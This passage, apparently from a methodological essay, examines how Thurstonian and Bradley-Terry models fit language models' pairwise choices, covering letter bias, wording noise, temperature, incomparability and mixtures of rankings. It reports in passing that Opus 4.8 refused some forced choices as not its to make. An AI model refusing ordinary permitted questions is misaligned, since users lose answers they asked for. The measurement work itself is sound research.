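| Which of two very different outcomes ranks higher | Order of the scores | Rarely |
| Ranks of closely matched values | Order of the scores | Yes, if some values are noisier |
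| Exchange rates between goods | Distances between scores | Yes |
| Whether a gamble is worth the average of its prizes | Distances between scores | Yes |
| Whether one outcome is noisier than another | Variances | Bradley–Terry can't express it |

Exchange rates are the most widely quoted of these findings. Mazeika and colleagues report, for example, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To calculate such rates, they ask about different quantities of each good and fit a curve to the resulting means:

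U(N) = a ln(N) + b

N is the quantity, and a and b are constants for that good. Quantities of two goods are equivalent if their curves give the same utility. The variances don't appear in this calculation, but they affect the fitted means, and because utility depends on the logarithm of quantity, small changes in those means produce larger changes in the exchange rate. For DeepSeek V3.2, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* gives a utility of −2.57 for saving one Christian and +2.49 for saving 1,000, so the slope a is about 0.73. Moving another group's curve up or down by 0.5 would change the exchange rate between that group and Christians by a factor of about two.

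An equal-noise model could produce a shift like this even if the language model values the goods equally. Extra noise brings an outcome's choice rates closer to 50 per cent, so Bradley–Terry pulls the outcome's score towards the middle. In an invented example, the true exchange rate between goods X and Y is one to one at every quantity, and both have a true slope of 0.7. Y is noisier, so the fit flattens its slope to 0.5. If the two fitted curves cross halfway up the logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000, one unit of X appears to be worth a quarter of a unit of Y, while 1,000 units of X appear to be worth about 4,000 units of Y.

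The same problem could affect the test of gambles. Mazeika and colleagues compare the fitted utility of a gamble with the average utility of its prizes and find that the two are closer in more capable language models. If a language model's choices are noisier when an option is a gamble, an equal-noise fit would pull the gamble's fitted utility towards the middle, and the language model would seem to misjudge the gamble. Their study of how language models discount future money is fairly safe from this problem. They fit a logistic curve directly to choices between $1,000 now and various later sums, and use only the point where the language model is equally likely to choose either. A normal curve would put that point in nearly the same place.

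Separate variances don't guarantee correct distances either. The discussion of fitting gave two sets of means and variances for outcomes A to E that predicted almost the same choices. The step from D to E was equal to the step from A to B in one set and nearly twice as large in the other. An exchange rate based on those steps would depend on which set the fitting procedure happened to produce.

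## What a fitted variance can measure

A large fitted variance means that an outcome's pooled choice rates are closer to 50 per cent than we would expect from its mean. This can happen because a language model is undecided about the outcome, changes its answer with the wording, favours one answer letter, or faces comparisons that have no clear answer. We cannot tell which of these happened from the variance alone.

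### Four readings of a large variance

Indecision, where the same prompt gets different answers on different runs, is closest to Thurstone's idea of an ambiguous specimen. The best evidence for it comes from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, in which seven open-weight language models compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, with four wordings and both option orders. Even within a single wording and order, the choices broke strong transitivity more than any equal-noise model could explain, so wording and order don't account for all the inconsistency. The rest may not be indecision, though, since a language model that gave the same cyclic answers every time would also break strong transitivity. The paper treats this result as evidence against all random utility models, including Thurstone's, but a Thurstonian model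 with separate variances can break strong transitivity too.

Prompt noise is easy to demonstrate. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine language models 18 dilemmas about values and collected 40 answers to each, 20 in each option order. Translating the dilemmas from Korean into English for eight of the models moved the choice rates by about 0.20 on average and reversed two to six majority choices per model. If a researcher pooled the two languages, these reversals would look like noise in the options.

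A position habit is a tendency to give the same letter regardless of which option it labels. On one dilemma, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all forty prompts, so each option won the twenty times it was labelled "B". *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, concludes from a review of earlier work that this bias is tied to the letter and acts as a fixed offset that differs between language models. Telling a language model that the options are in random order doesn't remove the bias.

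An outcome may also be hard to compare with others. A kayak and a year of theatre tickets are good in such different ways that a chooser might neither prefer one nor consider them equal. When Won and colleagues queried Opus 4.8 directly through Anthropic's API, it refused to make 10 per cent of the forced choices. It replied that a one-letter answer would distort a judgement that depends on the situation, or that the decision wasn't its to make.

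A study's design can rule out some of these interpretations. Mazeika and colleagues used one question template, with the options in two orders, for their main counts, so their fitted variances could reflect order effects but not changes in the question's wording.

### Three language models with the same counts

Suppose a researcher asks language models to choose between outcomes x and y, using two wordings and two option orders, and collects five answers to each of the four prompts. The table shows how often three invented models choose x.

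| Language model | Wording 1, x is "A" | Wording 1, x is "B" | Wording 2, x is "A" | Wording 2, x is "B" | Pooled count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 50 per cent on every prompt | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 20 |
| Certain, but reverses with the wording | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 20 |
| Always answers "A" | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 20 |

A fit to pooled counts uses only the last column. If the statistical model gives x a probability p of winning, the likelihood of a count of 10 is proportional to

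p¹⁰ (1 − p)¹⁰

for all three language models. If their counts also match on every other pair, the whole likelihood is the same function of the means and variances. The estimates, standard errors and log loss must then be the same too, and so must the effect of any prior or penalty. This is true of Bradley–Terry and of any other model fitted to these totals. Asking about more pairs or using a better optimiser can't help, because the pooling has already removed the difference.

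An outcome gets a large variance only if it wins about 50 per cent of the time against both much better and much worse outcomes. A single tie isn't enough, since two outcomes with equal means also tie. All three kinds of behaviour can produce near-even results against both. If x wins 12 of 20 against a much worse outcome, its wins in the four cells could be 3, 3, 3 and 3 for an undecided model, 5, 5, 1 and 1 for one sensitive to wording, or 5, 1, 5 and 1 for one that favours "A". If x also wins 8 of 20 against a much better outcome, it gets a large variance in all three cases.

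The three language models would differ in how their counts spread across many pairs. A model that gives twenty independent answers at 50 per cent would split them exactly 10 to 10 only 18 per cent of the time, whereas the other two models in the table would do so every time. A surplus of exact ties, like the one in the GPT-5.1 data, therefore suggests a cause other than indecision. But a Thurstonian model has no parameter for such a surplus, and the surplus wouldn't show whether wording or letters caused it. Finding that out requires keeping the four cells separate and varying the prompts systematically.

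### The case that "always A" expresses indifference

Mazeika and colleagues argue that order effects are a way for a language model to express indifference. A forced choice has no option for indifference, so a model with no preference might answer "A" every time as a placeholder. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, which is how a random utility model represents indifference.

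Mazeika and colleagues give three pieces of evidence that order effects are a learned way of showing neutrality. First, order effects are rarer in larger language models, which are also more confident in their choices. Second, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it always chose the money when the amount was raised to $10,000 and always chose the car when the amount was lowered to $1,000. Third, across many language models, utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately when the data were averaged over both orders. They call this last result strong evidence.

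Critics objected that the order of the options sometimes affects the answer more than the outcomes do. If swapping the two options can reverse a choice, the preference behind it must be weak, and the prompt may be measuring something other than preference.

The gain in accuracy doesn't settle this, because a letter habit that overrides real preferences would produce it too. Suppose a language model values a kayak 1 unit more than a mug, but the letter "A" adds 3 units to whichever option carries it. The model then answers "A" in both orders. If the researcher asks about each pair in only one order, whichever outcome is listed as "A" wins every close pair. These wins are random errors that make the fitted utilities less accurate. Averaging over both orders replaces them with ties, which reduce accuracy less. The fit would improve in the same way if the model valued the kayak and the mug equally.

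The improvement does show that the letter effect is largely separate from the outcomes, so averaging removes more error than information. But it also removes some information. If the units in this example are logits, the letter bonus lowers the kayak's pooled rate from 73 to 55 per cent, and twenty answers are too few to distinguish 55 per cent from indifference.

The choices between money and a car have the same problem. Suppose GPT-4o valued the car at $4,000, and its bias toward answering "A" could outweigh up to a twofold difference in value. It would then answer "A" in both orders for any amount between $2,000 and $8,000, but choose the car over $1,000 and choose $10,000 over the car. These answers would match all three published results, even though GPT-4o would prefer the car to $3,000.

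Buchanan and Foster found something similar with financial portfolios. When the order of presentation changed, the ranking of the portfolios stayed fairly stable but the strength of the preferences did not. This instability affected choices only when the model was nearly indifferent. That could happen because the model picks a particular letter to express indifference, or because it has a fixed bias toward a letter that is too small to reverse stronger preferences.

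### What happens when the letter habit weakens

A better test is to weaken a model's habit of picking the same letter regardless of which option it labels, and see whether the choices still split evenly. Won and colleagues measured how firmly each language model chose, using an index that is 0 if its choices split evenly on every dilemma and 1 if they are unanimous on every dilemma. They also counted the dilemmas on which a model gave the same majority letter in both orders of the options.

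This count has to be compared with chance. With twenty answers in each order, an undecided model gives mostly "A" 41 per cent of the time, mostly "B" 41 per cent of the time, and a tie otherwise. It therefore gives the same majority letter in both orders with probability 2 × 0.412² = 0.34, or on about 6 dilemmas in 18. DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated its letter on all 18 and Opus 4.8 on 11, both more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 9, which could be chance.

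| Language model and setting | Same majority letter in both orders | Firmness index |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, through a client that limited its reasoning | 18 of 18 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning | 4 of 18 | 0.63 |
| Opus 4.8, through Anthropic's command-line tool | 11 of 18 | 0.34 |
| Opus 4.8, directly and without reasoning | 7 of 18 | 0.66 |
| Opus 4.8, directly and with reasoning | 4 of 18 | 0.64 |

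Most of DeepSeek's choices became firm when it could reason. If its repeated letter had expressed a settled indifference, they should have stayed close to even. Opus 4.8 is even harder to explain by indifference. Its index nearly doubled when only the access route changed and reasoning stayed off, so its indifference would have to depend on the software that delivered the question.

But these results don't show that the language models had firm preferences all along. Reasoning could create a preference that a model lacked when it answered quickly, and Won and colleagues don't treat the answers given with reasoning as the models' true values. Their dilemmas also differ from the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used. A model that repeats the same letter may well be indifferent in some cases, but a researcher shouldn't assume this of every exact tie.

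### Order as one more source of variance

A defender of the paper replied to the critics that order effects don't contradict the Thurstonian model, because order is one of many factors that contribute to an outcome's variance and there is no reason to treat it differently from the others.

The reply is partly right. Suppose the letter "A" adds b to an option's utility. Asking half the questions in each order then has the same effect on the pooled rate as adding a random term to the difference between the two utilities, equal to b or −b with equal probability. This raises the variance of the difference by b², from σ_x² + σ_y² to

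σ_x² + σ_y² + b²

The model has no separate term for b², so the fit adds it to the outcomes' variances. If the habit is equally strong in every pair, each outcome's variance rises by about b²/2. With b = 1, true variances of 1 and 5 would become about 1.5 and 5.5, and their ratio would fall from 5 to about 3.7. A uniform letter habit therefore brings the ratio of the fitted variances closer to 1, so it can't by itself explain why one outcome has an unusually large variance. A letter habit could explain that only if it were stronger when that outcome is present.

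The extra term is also not normally distributed, which matters when b is large. With b = 3 and a standard deviation of 1 for the difference between the draws, an outcome with a lead of 1 wins 51 per cent of the time, while a normal curve with the same total variance gives 62 per cent. An outcome with a lead of 5 wins 99 per cent of the time, while the normal curve gives 94 per cent. The win rate stays nearly flat until the lead approaches the size of the habit, then rises quickly, and no set of variances reproduces this shape well across a whole list.

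A graph in the paper by Mazeika and colleagues, headed "Utility Variance Decreases With Scale", shows that utilities differ less between language models of similar ability as ability rises. The defender also cited this graph, but it doesn't show that any outcome's fitted variance falls.

Including order effects in the variance is reasonable if the aim is to predict counts pooled over the same two orders. But a user sees the options in only one order. A model that always answers "A" is fully predictable in that order, even though the fit gives each option a 50 per cent chance.

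### Sampling temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a language model's answers are. At a fixed prompt, it divides the gap between the logits of "A" and "B". If the temperature is τ, the log odds of "A" over "B" are

(u_A − u_B) / τ

In the random utility model of Buchanan and Foster, the temperature τ sets the scale of the Gumbel noise. Because τ is the same for every token, sampling adds the same amount of noise to every option, so temperature can't make one outcome noisier than another. If three pairs have logit gaps of 0.5, 1 and 2, the favoured options win 62, 73 and 88 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the gaps and raises the rates to 73, 88 and 98 per cent. A Bradley–Terry fit would double all the scores, and a Thurstonian fit would roughly halve every standard deviation relative to the spread of the means.

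If an outcome has a large fitted variance at a single fixed prompt, the sampler can't be causing the indecision, because it treats all outcomes alike. The language model must be computing smaller logit gaps in comparisons that include this outcome than the means would suggest.

Pooling over prompts complicates this result. Suppose one pair has log odds of 1.1 in both orders, and another has log odds of 12 in one order and 0 in the other. At a temperature of 1, the favoured outcome wins 75 per cent of the pooled answers in both pairs. At 0.25, it wins 99 per cent in the first pair and still only 75 per cent in the second. Temperature can therefore change which outcomes look noisier in pooled counts. As the temperature approaches zero, each prompt gets the same answer every time unless the logits are equal, so almost all the remaining variation comes from changes to the prompt. Comparing variances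 fitted at high and low temperatures would give a rough estimate of how much of the variance is due to sampling.

Mazeika and colleagues varied the temperature for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but compared only the fitted means, whose correlations were above 0.99. The number of answers per prompt affected the means more than temperature did. Correlations also don't depend on scale, so they would stay high even if all the variances had changed by a factor of ten. Researchers can't run this comparison on models without a temperature setting, such as Opus 4.8.

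### Checks on wording, and the activation probes

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether superficial changes to the prompt affect the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typos, and changed the capitalization, punctuation and spacing. They also replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2", and placed the questions after long software-engineering logs. In each test, they correlated the fitted means across versions and found the means highly stable.

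These checks are good evidence that the broad ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on one particular prompt. But close comparisons can still contain a lot of prompt noise even when correlations are high. Suppose the true means have a standard deviation of 1, and each wording shifts each mean by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The means from two wordings would have a correlation of 0.96. Yet for two outcomes whose true means are 0.1 apart, the two wordings would rank them in opposite orders 46 per cent of the time. The adaptive loop is designed to pick close pairs like these.

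The checks also don't test the variances. Correlating the fitted variances from the English and French versions would require no new answers. A high correlation would suggest that the noise comes from the outcome rather than the phrasing of the question, although a position habit that is stronger for some outcomes could also persist across languages. A low correlation would be harder to interpret because each variance has a large standard error. If these errors were as large as the real differences between outcomes, the correlation would be only about 0.5 even if the true variances were identical in both languages.

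The activation probes that Mazeika and colleagues trained offer another possible test. The probes used activations from each outcome on its own, without the question or the alternative, so their predicted variance can reflect only the text of the outcome. For Llama 3.2 1B, the probes predicted choices little better than chance.

The published accuracy figures don't test the variances. One could test them by replacing all the variances with a single common value and checking whether log loss on new pairs gets worse. If it did, the text of an outcome would contain information about its noise. This still wouldn't prove indecision, because long or awkwardly phrased outcomes might be more sensitive to changes in the prompt, and a probe could pick up on the length or phrasing.

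### Outcomes that are hard to compare

Suppose a language model chooses a kayak with a paddle over the same kayak without one 95 per cent of the time, but chooses either kayak over a year of theatre tickets close to 50 per cent of the time. If it were indifferent between the plain kayak and the tickets, anything clearly better than the plain kayak should also beat the tickets. Philosophers use this reasoning, called the small-improvement argument, to argue that some preferences are incomplete, meaning that the chooser neither prefers one option nor regards the two as equally good.

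This argument works on counts only if the improvement wins nearly every time. With equal noise, Bradley–Terry then allows the two win rates against the tickets to both be no closer to even than 81 and 19 per cent. Twenty answers per pair are usually enough to distinguish these rates from 50 per cent. If the paddle won only 65 per cent of the time, the two rates could be 58 and 42 per cent, which look the same as two ties in a small sample.

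Even a clear result could come from noise in the tickets alone, as in the milder example with outcomes A, B and C. If the two kayaks win 52 and 48 per cent of the time against the tickets, a Thurstonian model can match all three rates by giving the tickets a standard deviation 23 times that of the kayaks. If this explanation is right, the tickets should also lose often to plainly bad outcomes. For example, an outcome with the same noise as a kayak, but ten kayak standard deviations worse than the tickets, would still beat them a third of the time. Tickets with slightly better seats should beat the ordinary tickets only slightly more than half the time.

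If the model nearly always chooses the better seats over the worse ones, and the tickets over bad outcomes, then the noise comes from comparing boats with theatre tickets, and incomplete preferences become a more plausible explanation. Separate variances can't fit this pattern, for the same reason they couldn't fit the choices between the four holidays. But a language model with complete preferences could still produce it. The model might rank both boats above both sets of tickets in half its answers and below them in the other half, while always preferring the better boat and the better seats. Its pooled counts would match those of a model that chose at random between boats and tickets because it couldn't compare them.

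A habit of favoring one letter can produce part of the pattern. Suppose the label "A" always adds b to an option's utility and there is no other noise. If the paddle version is more than b better than the plain kayak, it wins in both orders. Both versions can still be within b of the tickets, so the model picks the same letter in both orders when it compares either one with the tickets. This can't happen with three versions of the kayak if each beats the one below it in both orders, because the best is then more than 2b above the worst and they can't both be within b of the tickets. A third version that also ties with the tickets therefore rules out a fixed letter habit. The published example with the car tests only one amount of money in the range where GPT-4o repeats its letter.

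In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study the same problem in people who choose between two answers from a language model. They prove that someone forced to choose between incomparable options will appear irrational, because they may choose at random and then choose differently the next time. An observer who assumes complete preferences would mistake these reversals for errors. A Thurstonian fit also assumes complete preferences, so it treats incomparability as variance.

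Language models may not choose "can't decide" when they should, even if they are offered that option. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave language models a set of preferences and asked which of two bundles those preferences favoured. When the preferences didn't settle the question, the two models in one test almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they correctly answered every matched question that had a definite answer. They instead used a lexicographic rule, which goes by the most important difference and ignores the rest. This test concerns reasoning about stated preferences, not a language model's own choices, but it shows that the lack of a "can't decide" answer is weak evidence of complete preferences. Refusals are unreliable too. When Won and colleagues added an agent-style system prompt, Opus 4.8's refusals fell from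 85 in 720 answers to none.

A language model that applies a fixed rule to two incomparable outcomes will choose the same one every time, and the fit may then give both a small variance. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a chooser may have gaps in its preferences and treat rising average confidence as a sign that preferences are becoming complete. But confidence would also rise if larger language models applied such rules more consistently.

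## Experiments and models that separate the sources of variation

Researchers can separate indecision from prompt noise by asking each question in several versions, repeating each version, and counting the answers to each version separately. Experiments like this have found that language models choose inconsistently even when the wording and option order stay fixed. The cause could be several competing rankings, outcomes with unequal noise, or the letters that label the options.

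### Asking every pair in every version

In a crossed design, the experimenter presents each pair of options to a language model in every combination of wording and option order, several times each. With four wordings, two orders and five repeats, each pair has eight combinations and forty answers. Disagreement among repeats of the same combination shows indecision. If the rate at which the model picks a given option changes between orders or wordings by more than chance, the prompt is affecting the choice.

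Unless each prompt is run more than once, a changed answer could come from the new wording or from chance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that taking one sample per prompt can exaggerate the prompt's effect. *Brittlebench* (2026), which scores language models on altered versions of test questions, calls its estimate of prompt variance only an upper bound.

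Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, had language models choose between baby names, numbers and invented cities. They used 50 wordings and both orders, and collected one answer for each combination of pair, wording and order. The two orders can't serve as repeats for Claude Haiku 4.5, which picked the first-listed name 82 per cent of the time. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) uses fewer wordings but runs each prompt twice, the minimum needed to see whether a model changes its answer to the same prompt. Repeats are unnecessary if the researcher can read the probabilities the model assigns to the two labels.

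The wordings also have to mean the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format and the level of reasoning the same. It is easy to break this rule by accident. Blumer and colleagues note that "Which item would you select first?" might favour names early in the alphabet, while "Which item do you prefer?" would not. Different answers to the two versions may be reasonable responses to two different questions.

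### How the two variances add

To model the crossed design, we can give each outcome an extra term for each wording. In wording k, the utility of outcome x is

μ_x + a_xk + e

The term a_xk is the same every time the language model sees wording k, and e is a new draw for every answer. Both are normal with mean zero. Let ω_x be the standard deviation of a_xk across wordings, and let σ_x now be the standard deviation of e alone. Within wording k, the rate is

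P(x over y in wording k) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y + a_xk − a_yk) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

If we average over all possible wordings, the a terms become another source of random variation. The difference between the two utilities is still normal, because it is a sum of independent normal terms, and its variance is the sum of theirs:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y² + ω_x² + ω_y²) )

A fit to pooled counts therefore estimates σ_x² + ω_x², the sum of the within-prompt and between-prompt variances. This is only approximate with a logistic curve, because the sum of normal and logistic noise isn't logistic.

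The next table shows two language models, each with a gap of 1 between the mean utilities of x and y. The standard deviations are those of the difference between the two utilities.

| | All variation within prompts | Most variation between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt standard deviation | 2 | 1 |
| Between-prompt standard deviation | 0 | 1.73 |
| Pooled rate for x | 69% | 69% |
| Rate in a wording one standard deviation worse for x | 69% | 23% |
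| Rate in a wording one standard deviation better for x | 69% | 99.7% |
| Two answers to the same wording agree | 57% | 80% |
| Two answers to different wordings agree | 57% | 57% |

The pooled rates match because 2² equals 1² + 1.73². But the second language model would choose y more often than x in 28 per cent of wordings, while the first never would. The last two rows suggest a check that needs no fitting. If answers to the same wording agree more often than answers to different wordings, the wording affects the language model's choices.

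A pair of options has only two orders, so a researcher can present both and estimate the effect of order. We can represent this effect by a term b, which we add to the utility gap between x and y when x comes first and subtract when x comes second. If the effect of order varies between outcomes, each outcome needs its own b.

The number of wordings limits how well we can estimate ω_x, because each wording gives only one value of a_xk, however many pairs and repeats we collect. Even if we knew those values exactly, the standard error of our estimate of ω_x² would be 82 per cent of the true value with four wordings, 47 per cent with ten and 20 per cent with fifty. For the second language model in the table, a rate averaged over four wordings also has a standard error of 17 percentage points, even with unlimited repeats. With forty answers per pair, it is therefore usually better to use ten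 wordings with two repeats than four wordings with five. Each outcome appears in many pairs, which makes up for the small number of repeats in each cell.

### Variance as hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, used human choices to test what happens to a fitted variance when the data omit an important part of the question. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is not in the model's input, such as who made the choice or what criterion they used. They trained a language model to read a chatbot's response and predict the mean and variance of the response's utility, using the Thurstonian formula. They interpret the variance as the effect of hidden context, not as uncertainty due to limited data.

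One test used a dataset in which people judged some pairs of responses by how helpful they were and others by how harmless. The model was fitted without information about which criterion applied. The variance of the means divided by the sum of that variance and the average fitted variance, called r², was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. Combining the criteria made the responses look much noisier, since the average fitted variance was 12 per cent of the variance of the means for helpfulness, 30 per cent for harmlessness and 89 per cent for the combined data.

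The same comparison would work for language models. A researcher could fit the answers to each wording separately, then fit the answers to all the wordings together, and see how much the variances grow. Each wording needs enough answers, because a small sample can give unstable variance estimates.

The formula is only an approximation for this kind of noise, because it assumes that the two utilities are drawn independently, while both responses in a comparison are judged by the same criterion. Two outcomes in a comparison also share a wording, so a wording that makes all sums of money more attractive would create the shared noise described earlier. The model above would then need to include the correlation between the terms a_xk for different sums.

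Variance from hidden context can still be useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a distribution of scores to each response to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. The harmful response ranked above the safe one 30.5 per cent of the time when they ranked responses by mean score, and 20.3 per cent of the time when they used the first percentile, which penalises responses with a large variance.

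### Inconsistency within a fixed prompt

Chawla, Thompson and Young used a crossed design in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Each of their four tasks has 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. In the moral task, based on the Moral Machine online experiment, the language model decides which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. The other tasks are the comparisons of jokes, city populations and half-lives described earlier. The four wordings vary whether the prompt assigns a role, such as a professional comedian, and which of two ways it phrases the question.

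Their test for strong transitivity has four steps:

1. Calculate each item's average win rate against all the others, and use it to order the items in every triad.
2. For each triad x, y, z, measure how far the rate for x over z falls below the larger of the rates for x over y and y over z. Count it as zero if it doesn't fall below, and average over all triads.
3. Fit a null model in which the choice rate depends only on the difference between two items' average win rates. The curve can have any shape that never falls.
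4. Simulate 1,000 datasets from the null model and compare their average shortfall with the real one.

Chawla and colleagues then repeated the test separately in each of the eight cells. They report results for 27 of the 28 combinations of language model and task. In all 27, the shortfall was significantly larger than the null model predicts. The excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. Each cell has one wording and one order, so differences between wordings or orders can't have caused these violations.

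The null model assumes equal noise, so these violations don't rule out a Thurstonian model with separate variances. In the example with outcomes A, B and C, one noisy outcome produced a shortfall of 19 points. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, had an average excess of 3.3 points on the Moral Machine. That average would result if about one triad in six had a 19-point shortfall and the rest had none.

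The labels are another possible cause. The experiment labels the two items with random letters to avoid a bias towards "A" or "B". But the published algorithm draws the letters once for each pair and keeps them on the same items in every wording and order. If a language model tends to choose some letters over others, one item has the same advantage in all eight cells.

For example, suppose the log odds are 1 for x over y, 1 for y over z and 2 for x over z, which gives rates of 73, 73 and 88 per cent. If z happens to have a letter that the language model favours in the comparison with x, and this lowers the log odds by 1.5, the rate for x over z falls to 62 per cent. This violates strong transitivity in every cell, and more repeats only make the violation more significant. Chawla and colleagues mention that the test could be repeated with fixed labels but focus on wording and order. Drawing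 new letters for every answer would prevent the problem.

One of their examples is harder to explain with a Thurstonian model. On the Moral Machine, GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, sacrifices a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. No set of variances can produce a majority cycle. But this is only one of 19,600 triads, and it comes from the pooled counts, where differences between wordings can create a cycle. A fixed letter preference could also create one.

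A better test of the Thurstonian model would change step 3 to fit separate means and variances in each cell, simulate choices from that fit, and count majority cycles as well as shortfalls. If the real data had clearly more cycles than the simulations, separate variances could not be the whole explanation.

### Several rankings and a coin flip

Chawla and colleagues explain the violations differently. They propose that a language model has several rankings, each consistent, and uses one of them for each answer. Their statistical model allows up to five. It picks ranking k with probability π_k, then applies the coin-flip version of Bradley–Terry given earlier, with that ranking's own scores and its own coin-flip probability α_k:

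P(x over y) = Σ_k π_k [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(−(θ_xk − θ_yk))) ]

The coin flip stands for cases where a language model declines to choose and says it is picking at random.

The effective number of rankings, calculated from the weights π_k, summarises a fit. Two rankings with equal weights give 2, while weights of 90 and 10 per cent give 1.38. The table shows this number for each language model and task, followed in brackets by the median excess shortfall across the eight cells, in percentage points.

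| Language model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 (7.8) | 4.08 (2.1) | 1.64 (2.4) | 2.99 (1.7) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 (2.6) | 1.99 (1.9) | 2.00 (1.2) | 2.18 (1.7) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 (8.6) | 1.00 (4.1) | 1.00 (2.8) | 1.00 (2.4) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 (3.3) | 1.00 (3.1) | 3.12 (1.1) | 1.00 (1.1) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 (9.2) | 1.00 (7.7) | 3.49 (5.8) | 4.86 (6.3) |
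| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 (3.9) | 4.48 (5.5) | 1.88 (3.8) | 3.03 (3.0) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 (8.6) | 2.97 (–) | 1.00 (1.7) | 1.11 (0.02) |

The fit finds a single ranking in eight of the 28 cases, and all eight still have excess violations. A single ranking with a coin flip can't explain these violations, because its choice rates still rise with the gap between scores and so satisfy strong transitivity. The fit may have missed a minor ranking, but these cases are a good reason to try separate variances. The number of rankings also predicts the size of the violations poorly. For example, OLMo has one ranking on half-lives and an excess of 7.7 points, while GPT-OSS has nearly four rankings on the Moral Machine and an excess of 2.6 points.

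The highest numbers are less reliable. In tests on simulated data, the procedure recovered the rankings well when there were few, less well when there were five, and poorly when coin flips dominated. A value of 4.89 is almost the maximum the fit allows. Four of the fits in the table also failed the sampling algorithm's convergence checks.

Gemma 4's single ranking favours saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. When the mixture is fitted to human answers, a similar ranking has a weight of 59 per cent, and another, which favours saving doctors and executives over children and pregnant women, has a weight of 26 per cent. The human rankings could belong to different people. It is less clear what several rankings mean for one language model, because the fit uses only the total wins for each pair. One ranking could describe the model's choices under prompts that assign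 a role, and another its choices under prompts that don't. Fitting the mixture separately in each cell would show whether several rankings remain when the prompt is fixed.

Different mixtures of rankings can also give the same pairwise counts. If a language model follows one ranking half the time and its reverse the other half, it chooses each outcome in every pair 50 per cent of the time, just as a model choosing at random would. Asking for a full ranking of three outcomes in one answer could separate these cases, because the model that switches between two rankings would give only two of the six possible orders, while the random one would give all six equally often. However, a ranking task may not draw on the same preferences as a forced choice.

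### A city with two ranks

The mixture for DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two rankings with a combined weight of 41 per cent and 41st in the ranking with the most weight. A Thurstonian model would instead give Denver a large variance. The two explanations can look alike, but they predict different rates of choosing Denver over individual cities.

In a simplified version, Denver is third in 41 per cent of answers and 41st in the rest, while all the other cities keep their places. Denver then beats each city between those two places 41 per cent of the time. Under a normal distribution with the same mean and spread, Denver would beat the 10th city about 20 per cent of the time and the 35th about 70 per cent.

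| Opponent's place | Two fixed ranks for Denver | Normal distribution for Denver |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0% | 10% |
| 10th | 41% | 20% |
| 35th | 41% | 70% |

Plotting an outcome's win rates against its opponents' scores would help explain its large variance. A long flat stretch suggests that the outcome switches between two positions, and a steady rise suggests something closer to normal noise. Separate plots for each prompt wording would show whether the wording causes the switch.

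### What the held-out gains can show

Chawla and colleagues compared ordinary Bradley–Terry, Bradley–Terry with a coin flip, and the full mixture. They split the pairs into five groups, fitted each model to four of them, and predicted the choice rates in the fifth. The mixture usually had the lowest squared error or tied for it. Its advantage was largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

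They suggest that the gains are small for jokes and cities because the fits there have close to one ranking. But in their results, five of the seven language models have clearly more than one ranking for jokes, and four do for cities. If the extra rankings hardly improve predictions, they may reflect little about how the language models choose.

The gains show that ordinary Bradley–Terry is too simple for some of these data, but not that several rankings are the reason, since any model that relaxes the assumption of equal noise might improve on it. With 50 items, ordinary Bradley–Terry has 49 free parameters, the version with a coin flip has 50, a Thurstonian model with separate variances has 98 and a mixture of five rankings has 254. The Thurstonian model is the obvious one to add to the comparison, because if it predicted new pairs as well as the mixture, the simpler explanation would be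 that some items are noisier than others.

### Testing every possible mixture at once

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested for mixtures of rankings without fitting a mixture model. They asked five language models which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as physical care, loyalty or fairness. They used six sets of acts, ranging from more to less severe, and presented each set in both orders. Across the five models, this gave 60 choice sets of 21 pairs each. They read the probability of each answer from the first token, so the rates have no sampling error.

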